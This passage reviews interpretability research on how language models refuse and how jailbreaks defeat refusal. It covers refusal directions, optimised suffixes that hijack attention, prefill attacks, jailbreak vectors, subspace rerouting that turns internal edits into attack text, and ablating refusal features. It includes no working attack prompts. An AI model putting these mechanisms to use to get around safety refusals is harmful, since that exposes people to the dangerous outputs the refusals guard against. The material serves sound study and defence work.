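*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Arditi and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet this definition, because they added the direction while the rest of the model ran normally. Later layers still had to turn the altered activation into a sentence about the dangers of yoga. The direction is sufficient only in the weaker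 sense that adding it produces a refusal when the rest of the model is working.

Sufficiency varies between models, even in the weak sense. When Siu and colleagues used the affine method on Llama 3.1 70B, suppressing refusal worked on 78% of harmful requests, but adding the direction made the model refuse only about 30% of harmless ones. This fits the original selection, which Llama 3 70B narrowly passed.

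The direction isn't always necessary for refusal either. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and Llama 2's default one tells the model to avoid harmful content. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests. Adding the default system prompt reduced this to 4.4%. The judge counted harmful answers rather than refusals, but such a large drop suggests that the model could still refuse requests without the direction. The same system prompt had little effect on Qwen 7B, whose rate was 75.5% with it, compared with 79.2%.

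*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that removal experiments can mislead because setting activations to zero can push them outside their normal range. A behaviour may then disappear because the edit disrupted the model. The capability scores are evidence against widespread disruption, but they can't rule out disruption that affects only refusal. The paper also notes that removing a component cannot show that researchers have found all the relevant ones.

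Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example of this problem. If changing activations changes refusal, that is evidence that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. They use the term "control handle" for what steering finds.

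Joshi and colleagues also cite Arditi and colleagues' paper as an example of researchers describing purely correlational evidence in causal language. That seems unfair, because the paper centres on two interventions. Joshi and colleagues' stricter standard for necessity is also debatable. They argue that average effects can't show whether a particular request would have received a different answer without the component. But an experimenter can test this by running the same request with and without the direction and comparing the answers. Their objection to uniqueness is harder to answer, because finding one way to control refusal doesn't rule out others.

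It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple name. Their experiment on four base models, which have had only pretraining, partly supports the first reading. Harmful requests activated the direction both before and after fine-tuning. Since pretraining alone doesn't teach refusal, the direction probably represented something about the request, which fine-tuning then connected to refusal. If so, removing the direction may stop a model from refusing by keeping it from detecting the harm.

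Newer work gives mixed evidence on how widely a single direction can control refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction controls whether answers open as refusals in three small models, and that one intervention raised the share of such openings to 100% in two of them. But a model can open with a refusal and still comply, as an edited Qwen 72B did in one answer in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies jailbreaks that supply the beginning of the model's answer, found no single direction that could restore refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

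## What a jailbreak prompt does inside the model

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it must make the model comply by changing its activations. Several groups have compared activations with and without a jailbreak, mostly in small open-weight models. They often find changes similar to those researchers make deliberately when they intervene on a model's internals, such as a weaker refusal signal. The groups disagree about whether different jailbreaks produce these changes in the same way.

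### A suffix that suppresses the refusal direction

After identifying the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues examined an optimised suffix, a near-gibberish string that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat. They chose 128 harmful requests that the model usually refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length as a control, since adding any text might disturb the model.

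The researchers measured how closely the activations at the last token before the answer matched the refusal direction. The match was strong for the plain requests, with or without the random string. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, so the suffix text alone had much of the same effect as ablating the direction.

Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. These eight normally attended to the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they attended to it instead and contributed much less to refusal.

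This evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, as the paper acknowledges. It shows only that the two changes happen together, because the experiment didn't test whether restoring the heads' attention would bring refusal back. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* later argued.

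### Blocking the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the attention explanation with interventions. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each on a single request, and then tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

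They sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks from these attempts and blocked different paths by which the suffix could affect later tokens. Blocking the path from the suffix to the markers between the user's text and the answer consistently made the attacks fail, while blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the first words of the answer, stopped them only occasionally.

The suffix does more than make the model say "Sure" and continue from there. Even when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeing opening themselves, blocking the path still turned more than 60% of the successful attacks into failures for most suffixes.

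The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful request, but one attack failed and the other succeeded. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful run into the failed one made the jailbreak work in most cases. This suggests that most of the effect of suffix attacks depends on a few token positions.

To measure how far a suffix takes over those positions, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last marker in some layer, and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix. Then:

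$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

All the tokens' scores add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25.

The optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak with an instruction to cooperate. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in a layer chosen using separate requests. The correlation held even among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success. But dominance leaves much of the difference in success between suffixes unexplained.

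Finally, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers. They tested this on suffix attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general tests fell by at most about two percentage points. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the test included only suffix attacks.

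### Does every jailbreak draw attention away from the request?

Hu, Chen and Ho argue in *Attention Slipping* (2025) that other jailbreaks work in a similar way. They measured the share of attention a model gives to the harmful request with the jailbreak text, and divided it by the share without that text. A ratio of 0.5 means the jailbreak halved that share.

The first experiment followed suffix attacks on four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models also showed a large drop.

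Hu and colleagues then studied many-shot prompts and automatically refined prompts. They had no series of gradually improving prompts to compare, so they took finished ones and replaced part of the jailbreak text with placeholders. When more of the original text was intact, the prompts succeeded more often and the models attended less to the request.

Some of this decline is inevitable, since any added text takes attention from the request. The suffix experiment gives a rough estimate of this effect, because the suffix had the same length throughout. An unoptimised suffix lowered the ratio only to about 0.8, so dilution alone can't explain the fall to 0.3. The effect is harder to estimate for the other attacks, because meaningful text would probably attract more attention than a row of placeholders whether or not it jailbroke the model.

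Hu and colleagues also built a defence that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens, and it reduced the success of jailbreaks. They offer two possible explanations. Attention may return to the harmful request, which the model then refuses, or it may settle on the jailbreak text, so that the model loses track of the request and gives a useless answer. The defence's success supports their theory only if the first explanation is right.

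Hu and colleagues call the loss of attention to the request universal, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues found extreme dominance mainly in optimised suffixes. These claims are compatible because many jailbreaks could reduce attention to the request, with optimised suffixes reducing it unusually far.

### Components that favour agreement or refusal

*JailbreakScope*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, offers a broader comparison. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *JailbreakLens*. The paper covers seven attack strategies and five models: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Vicuna, which is Llama with further fine-tuning. Because all five models are related, similar results across them are weaker evidence than similar results across five unrelated models would be.

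He et al. trained probes on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, each paired with a safe rewrite. In one pair, the harmful request was for ways to steal personal information, and the safe one was for ways to protect it. From the middle layers of Llama 2 7B onward, the probes distinguished harmful requests from safe ones with close to 99% accuracy on pairs not used in training.

The researchers then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. Most looked safe in the early layers, where the probes were also less accurate. In later layers, the results varied by type of attack. In the last layers of Llama 2 7B, nested stories and requests disguised as other tasks still looked safe, while some automatically written prompts looked harmful. The researchers had trained the probes on short, plain requests, and jailbreak prompts are often long and strange, so the probes may have labeled some of them safe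 because the text was unfamiliar.

He and colleagues also scored every attention head and feed-forward layer by how much its output favoured a refusing word over an agreeing one ("Sorry" over "Sure" in Llama 2 7B). Only a few components mattered much, mostly in later layers. One head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The table shows how active these two heads were in Llama 2 7B. A value of 1 is a head's normal activity, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

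| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by other language models | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Request disguised as another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Nested stories | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Request encoded in a programming problem | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Prompts evolved by a search program | 0.02 | 0.76 |
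| Automatically varied templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks strengthen agreement and weaken refusal. Their results support the claim about agreement, since the agreement head was more active under jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of seven attacks and five models, though sometimes only slightly. The claim about refusal is too strong, because in eight of those combinations the refusal head stayed within 2% of its normal activity on harmful requests.

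There are three possible explanations for how a jailbreak could work while the refusal head is fully active. The attacks succeeded on only 23% to 41% of requests to Llama 2 7B, so if the averages include failed attempts, those may hide a drop in the head's activity in the successful ones. Agreement can also outweigh refusal. In one suffix example, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the model's likeliest next words, but "Sure" was well ahead by the last layers. Finally, the model may start to refuse and then comply. He and colleagues tracked one such answer token by token. The refusal head was active during the opening apology and then faded, after which the model began to help.

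He and colleagues also found that attacks with larger effects on these heads tended to score as safer on the probes, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. Some correlation is built in, because they used the probes' directions to choose the agreeing and refusing words, then used those words to find the heads. And because they measured the heads without switching them off, the study doesn't establish that the heads caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

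### The case for a shared mechanism

If dissimilar jailbreaks work in the same way, reversing the effect of one should also stop the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough, they ran requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in the activations. They call the result a jailbreak vector:

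$$v = \text{mean}(\text{with jailbreak} - \text{without jailbreak})$$

Ball and colleagues ran their main experiments on four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak. In these models, the vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in partly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. As a check, the researchers also made a vector from translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and found it much less similar to the others.

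Next, they reran successful jailbreaks and subtracted the vectors, including those from other types of jailbreak, while the model ran. The success rate started at 100% because only successful jailbreaks were used, and it fell below 14% on average for every vector in all four models. Vectors from gibberish suffixes also stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% of the attacks working, so disrupting the model explains only part of the effect.

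A less interesting explanation for these results is that subtracting a jailbreak vector might push the model towards refusing in general, much as adding the refusal direction does. A model that refuses everything will resist every jailbreak, however each one works. In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed clearly away from a direction for harmfulness, so subtracting them would make any request look more harmful to the model.

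Ball and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeating the experiment. In most models, the remaining vectors were much less effective at stopping attacks. On Vicuna 13B, 48% of the attacks still worked, up from 2% with the original vectors. On Llama 2 13B the figure rose from zero to 58%, though that test used only 37 attacks. On MPT 7B it barely changed, from 4.5% to 6.6%. Making the request look harmless therefore seems central to how the jailbreaks work in most of these models. But the reduced vectors still stopped more attacks than random vectors did, so the jailbreaks appear to share something else.

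Subtracting the vectors also damaged some models. It worked best on Qwen 14B, but it lowered that model's score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, by up to 16 percentage points, so some of the protection may have come from impairing the model. The jailbreaks that made requests look least harmful were also not the most successful, which suggests that the drop in apparent harmfulness is only part of the explanation.

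### The case for several mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach a different conclusion. They built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open-weight models. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear and used a single direction in the activations, while others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

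The probes' accuracy on attack methods included in their training data was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four models, where guessing would give 50%. It stayed at 74% or higher for the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety fine-tuning. If all jailbreaks succeeded because of one simple feature, probes trained on some methods should also have worked on the others.

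Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with 21% of them on average. Steering towards compliance raised this to 41% with one type of neural-network probe and 28% with the linear probe. Steering away from compliance lowered it to 5% and 15%, respectively. Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. But the advantage may come from the neural-network method's flexibility, since it calculated a separate change for each activation while the linear method added the same vector everywhere.

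A probe could also do poorly on a new attack because the attack shifts all its prompts to one side of the line the probe draws between success and failure. The probe's accuracy would then be low even if it still ranked the successful attempts above the failed ones. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist which their probes can't detect.

### How both could be right

Ball and colleagues compared the same request with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. Most jailbreaks might make a request look less harmful, even if what determines whether a particular attempt succeeds varies from one method to another. The studies also used different models, and Kirch and colleagues found large differences between models.

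Another possibility is that different jailbreaks produce the same effect through different mechanisms. An optimised suffix could draw attention away from the request, while a story could make the request look harmless. Either would leave the model with a weak refusal signal just before it answers. Restoring that signal would stop both attacks, as Ball and colleagues found, even though a probe trained on one might miss the other.

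To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run both experiments on the same models with the same attacks. Another useful test would be to block the path from the jailbreak text to the final markers, which Ben-Tov and colleagues showed defeats optimised suffixes. If this also defeated attacks that use stories or persuasion, the attacks would probably have more in common than their end result. Any test that restores refusal should include harmless requests, to check that the model hasn't begun refusing everything. A probe tested on a new attack should be judged on both its accuracy and how well it ranks the attempts.

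### A jailbreak traced in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., March 2025) examines a jailbreak that worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly by delaying its refusal. The prompt disguised a dangerous word so that Claude had to piece it together from its letters, then asked for instructions. Claude refuses the same request when someone asks plainly. Here it wrote out the word, started to give instructions, and refused only after finishing a sentence.

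The trace of Claude's features suggests why Claude began to answer before refusing. Separate pathways worked out different letters of the word, and the letters came together only in the text Claude wrote. Until then, Claude had no internal representation of the whole word, so the features that normally detect a dangerous request had little to respond to. By the time Claude had written the word, it was already answering. Features that favour a grammatical continuation helped keep it writing until the sentence ended, and it refused at the start of the next one.

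This example covers only one prompt in one model, but it shows that a jailbreak can succeed without suppressing an existing refusal signal. The signal may instead appear late. Measurements taken only at the end of the prompt can miss this, because what the model writes afterward is part of the explanation.

### From activations back to text

Researchers can also start with an internal change and look for text that produces it. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes a version of this called subspace rerouting. The researchers first identify activation patterns that occur when a model answers instead of refusing. They then run an automated search for text that makes a harmful request produce one of those patterns. The method worked on several small open-weight models, so text can sometimes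 reproduce the effect of an internal intervention.

Like the search in *Refusal Before Decoding*, the method needs a model's weights, but it produces only text, which anyone could send to a closed service. If the text still worked there, research on the internals of open models would also help people attack models whose internals they can't access.

There is limited evidence that jailbreaks optimised on open-weight models carry over to closed ones, and Arditi and colleagues, citing earlier work, say it is unclear whether they do. The "universal" suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied work on many requests to the model they were made for, but not necessarily on other models. The differences that Kirch and colleagues found between models are another reason to expect uneven transfer. The separate classifiers that guard some closed services may also block these jailbreaks. The company that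 owns a closed model doesn't face the transfer problem, because it has the weights and can run the same kind of search on the model itself.

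## How refusal is spread over directions, heads and features

Chat models largely stop refusing when researchers remove a single direction from their activations. This edit acts at every layer on the residual stream, which collects the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer. The edit therefore can't show how many of those parts contribute to refusal, or whether removing a different direction would have worked just as well.

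### Many directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by searching instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps to reduce a penalty with three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{remove}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first part is large if the model still refuses harmful requests with the direction removed. The second is large if the model still answers harmless requests with the direction added. The third is large if removing the direction changes the model's answers to harmless requests. Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its part.

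Removing the direction found by the search suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference of averages, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 with the difference of averages removed and 56.7 with the searched direction removed. Across seven models, using the searched direction avoided an average of 40% of the loss. So some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from a link between refusal and correcting false claims.

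Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole sets of directions. They took several directions at right angles, $b_1$ to $b_N$, and required every mixture of them to control refusal too:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The $\lambda$s are the amounts of each direction in the mixture. They can't be negative, because a negative amount would push the model away from refusing. Mixtures of two directions fill the wedge between them, and mixtures of more directions fill a cone. The search found cones with several dimensions, so the models have infinitely many directions that control refusal.

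Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected in later layers. They report several refusal directions that pass.

However, a search that can try any direction may find some that the model never uses by itself. This search also relied partly on the ordinary refusal direction, because the researchers created its target examples of compliance and refusal by removing that direction on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones. The cones are good evidence that refusal can be turned off in many ways, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms normally produce it.

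*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* kept the averaging method but computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These include refusals of requests that involve hate speech or crime, are too vague to answer, need abilities the model lacks, or are harmless but sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

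The researchers then steered three models along each direction. Every direction made the models refuse more, including on harmless requests, and the directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One led a model to stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. But at the reported strengths, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which left little room for differences in refusal rates to appear.

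Removing the directions was more informative. The table gives the share of refusals that each edit turned into non-refusals.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from all 11 categories together | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Averaging over all the categories cancels much of what is specific to each one, so the success of the mixed direction suggests that the 11 kinds of refusal share a component. It is less clear how much they share. According to the paper, removing the general safety direction alone made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but in this comparison that direction overturned only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals in the three models.

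### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the markers that follow, they cluster by whether the model refuses. Leaving those markers out of the prompt lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B.

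Steering a model towards "harmful" also makes it refuse, which is expected if the harmfulness signal feeds the refusal signal. To distinguish the two, one experiment used a task in which they should push the model's reply in opposite directions, and steering had those opposite effects. A single signal measured in two places would be unlikely to produce opposite effects.

Later work suggests that the separation between refusal and harm is easy to overstate. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 paper by an independent researcher, withdrew its own earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim rested on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions. Much of that apparent separation came from harmless requests with alarming words, which models sometimes refuse, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

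The author then varied harm and alarming words independently, with 120 requests in each of four groups. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of the ordinary ones. Refusal therefore depended mostly on harm and less on wording. The 59% may overestimate the effect of wording, because the two harmless groups came from different datasets.

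Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, also found that the directions for harm and refusal were closely aligned wherever they could measure both. However, they took these measurements just before the answer begins. If a model first judges the request and then turns that judgement into a refusal at the markers, the two signals should look alike by that point, so the result is compatible with separate signals earlier on.

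### What the prefill study found

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* is mainly about prefill attacks, which begin the model's answer with agreeable text. The prompt stays the same, and a transformer's computation at earlier positions can't depend on later ones, so the attack can't change what the model computed while reading the request. In the small Qwen model, a prefill still cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

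One experiment tested whether a single direction in the activations distinguishes the requests a model refuses from those it answers. With a full-strength prefill, the model refused too rarely for the two groups to be compared. With a weaker prefill, it refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29.

The study measures how well a direction separates the two groups by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen answered one:

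$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{\text{all pairs of one refused and one answered request}}$$

Suppose three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a refused and an answered request, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen to separate the groups.

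The difference between the average activations of the two groups had an AUC of 0.648. A search over every layer and the first four positions of the answer found no single direction with an AUC above 0.727, and even that is probably too high, because it is the best of many attempts on only 70 requests. A linear probe trained on the same kind of activations reached about 0.85. The paper concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several directions.

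That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A linear probe also uses a single direction, so if one reaches 0.85, then 0.727 is a ceiling only for directions found by averaging. The results better support the conclusion that averaging is a poor way to find the direction that predicts this decision. The gap between the two methods appeared in four sizes of Qwen but not in SmolLM2 1.7B, which refused only 63% of plain harmful requests.

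The study also tested whether steering could restore refusals during the attack. Steering along the difference between refused and answered requests restored none. Adding a direction for harmfulness at the answer's token positions restored 48%, compared with 14% for random directions.

A third attempt worked better. It took the average activations early in ordinary refusals and subtracted the average activations early in attacked answers. Adding the difference back restored refusal on 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. As described, the edit is again a single vector, although the paper presents it as restoring a whole internal state, something it says a single direction can't do. The result seems to be evidence that one well-chosen direction can restore refusal if the edit comes early enough in the answer.

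### Refusals are weaker when models use tools

Rodríguez and colleagues asked whether refusal works the same way when a model can use tools as when it only talks. Tools are programs that do things such as send an email or search a database. The researchers gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks in two forms, as a conversation and as an instruction to use tools.

All eight refused less often with tools. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma 4 12B from 93.5% to 78.0%. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the instructions told the model to reply in ordinary prose. (The two rates rely on different judges, a language model for conversations and a check for the relevant tool calls, so part of the gap may come from the measurement.)

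A direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91, so the models were detecting harm. But the signal had to be stronger for them to refuse a tool request than to refuse in conversation. When it was weak, models usually refused in conversation but often went ahead with the tool.

To compare how robust the two kinds of refusal are, Rodríguez and colleagues removed a refusal direction in graded doses:

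$$v' = v - \lambda\,(v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary removal, and larger values push past zero. The tests used only requests that the model initially refused in both settings, and $\lambda$ was increased only until the model could no longer do harmless tasks. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusals of tool use did so at a lower $\lambda$.

The researchers call this result only suggestive, since a direction may fit one setting better than the other. A text-based attack also supports it. Using the same limited suffix search in both settings, they broke 92% of Qwen3 8B's tool refusals and 25% of its conversational refusals. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 100% and 0%.

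A lower dose doesn't have to mean a different mechanism, because it would also be enough if a tool request only just triggered refusal. A separate experiment, on the neurons that contribute most to the harm signal, gives evidence that the mechanisms differ somewhat. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons chosen for one setting weakened the signal in that setting more than switching off those chosen for the other. The exception was gpt-oss 20B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts.

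### How to score an attention head

The usual way to find out whether an attention head matters is to remove it and measure the change. If $R$ is the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, the score of head $h$ is:

$$s(h) = R(\text{full model}) - R(\text{model without } h)$$

Experimenters remove a head by setting its output to zero or, less disruptively, by replacing it with the head's average output on other text. A high score means that refusal depends on the head. Removing a head is a stronger test of this than measuring how active it is, as He and colleagues did.

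*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* applied the removal test to the small Qwen model, which has 28 layers with 12 heads each. Removing any one of the 336 heads left the refusal rate unchanged. The author confirmed that the edits changed the model's scores for the next word, so a faulty experiment didn't explain the result. Removing all the heads in a middle layer also left refusal at 100%. Removing the first layer's attention, or all the attention in the model, eliminated refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish. Results were similar in a 14-billion-parameter model, where the author found no single component whose removal selectively eliminated refusal.

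Some heads may contribute to refusal even though every head scored zero. The refusal rate started at 100%, so a head could make refusals noticeably less likely without changing any final answers. A finer measure, such as the probability of a refusing first word, might have shown differences between heads.

Testing heads one at a time also misses backups. If either of two heads is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so each scores zero even though removing both would stop the refusal. Testing every pair would find these backups, but 336 heads form 56,280 pairs, and the groups that matter may have more than two heads.

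In their comparison of conversation and tool use, Rodríguez and colleagues removed small groups of heads that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. With 16 heads in each group, only three of the eight models showed the expected pattern, in which each group mattered more in its own setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads chosen for conversation weakened the harm signal in tool use more than removing the heads chosen for tool use did. The researchers warn that other heads may partly compensate for the missing ones. They also cite an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that heads whose activity predicts harm aren't necessarily the ones that safety depends on.

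Some methods jailbreak models through selected heads, and a fair test of these methods needs random heads as a control. The safest conclusion from the removal studies is that refusal in these models doesn't depend on any one head.

### Sparse autoencoders and dormant features

Heads and neurons may simply be the wrong units to test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of features. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

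$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each number in $z$ is the activity of one feature, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives each feature its own direction. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding $h$ accurately with few active features, which encourages features that each correspond to one thing, such as violence or legal language. To remove a feature, a researcher sets its number to zero before rebuilding the vector.

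Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* to look for the features behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction and discarded those that made little difference. This left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them jailbroke Llama 70% of the time and Gemma 33% of the time. Removing the same number of random active features jailbroke Llama on no requests and Gemma on five.

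Many of the selected features, including 77 of Llama's 110, were inactive on the requests used to select them. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the edit, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. They attribute the drop to dormant features that switch on and take over when the active ones are removed. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

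The explanation fits the numbers, but some of the newly active features may have little to do with refusal. In Llama, 74% of the newly active features switched on at the markers around the user's text, nearly always at the marker that opens the prompt. Many of the features have labels about punctuation or programming. A large edit could disturb the model enough to activate unrelated features.

To check whether the dormant features were real backups, Prakash and colleagues switched them on during harmless requests. Gemma began to describe meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it on the grounds that it was illegal. Llama only produced garbled text that included the word "no". The evidence for real backups is therefore better in Gemma.

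The researchers also found a second set of features whose activity was related to that of the first. In Llama, removing only this second set jailbroke 330 of 372 requests. These features look more like another step in the same process than like backups, because removing backups shouldn't matter while the main features are working.

Prakash and colleagues cite a study in which two sparse autoencoders, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. An exact count of "refusal features" therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model.

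*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to explain why its 11 directions had such similar effects. It found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of features for particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Steering along any of the directions activates the core, which makes the model refuse, while the tail influences how the model words the refusal.

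### From active features to influential ones

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. It doesn't show what later layers do with them. A transcoder, by contrast, imitates a feed-forward layer: it reads what goes into the layer and predicts what comes out, using sparse features in between. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at layer $j$ can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one:

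$$\hat m^{(l)} = \sum_{j=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,j\to l}\, z^{(j)}$$

Here $\hat m^{(l)}$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward part of layer $l$. Lindsey and colleagues' substitute for Claude was of this type.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Its nodes are the active features and the candidate next words, and its connections show how much each node directly affects another. If $u_s$ is the activity of the source and $u_t$ the value of the target, the strength of the connection is:

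$$e_{s\to t} = \left|\,u_s\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial u_s}\right|$$

In words, the effect is the source's activity multiplied by how strongly the target responds to it. Suppose one feature has an activity of 10, but each unit raises the score for a refusing word by only 0.01. Its effect is 0.1. A second feature has an activity of only 2, but each unit raises the score by 0.5, so its effect is 1, ten times that of the first. The first feature might represent the topic of the request, which later layers use for other purposes.

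Features also act through one another. To include these indirect effects, researchers multiply the strengths along each path and add up the results. If $M$ is the table of direct effects, suitably scaled, the total influence comes from $M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots$, where $M^2$ covers the two-step paths and $M^3$ the three-step paths.

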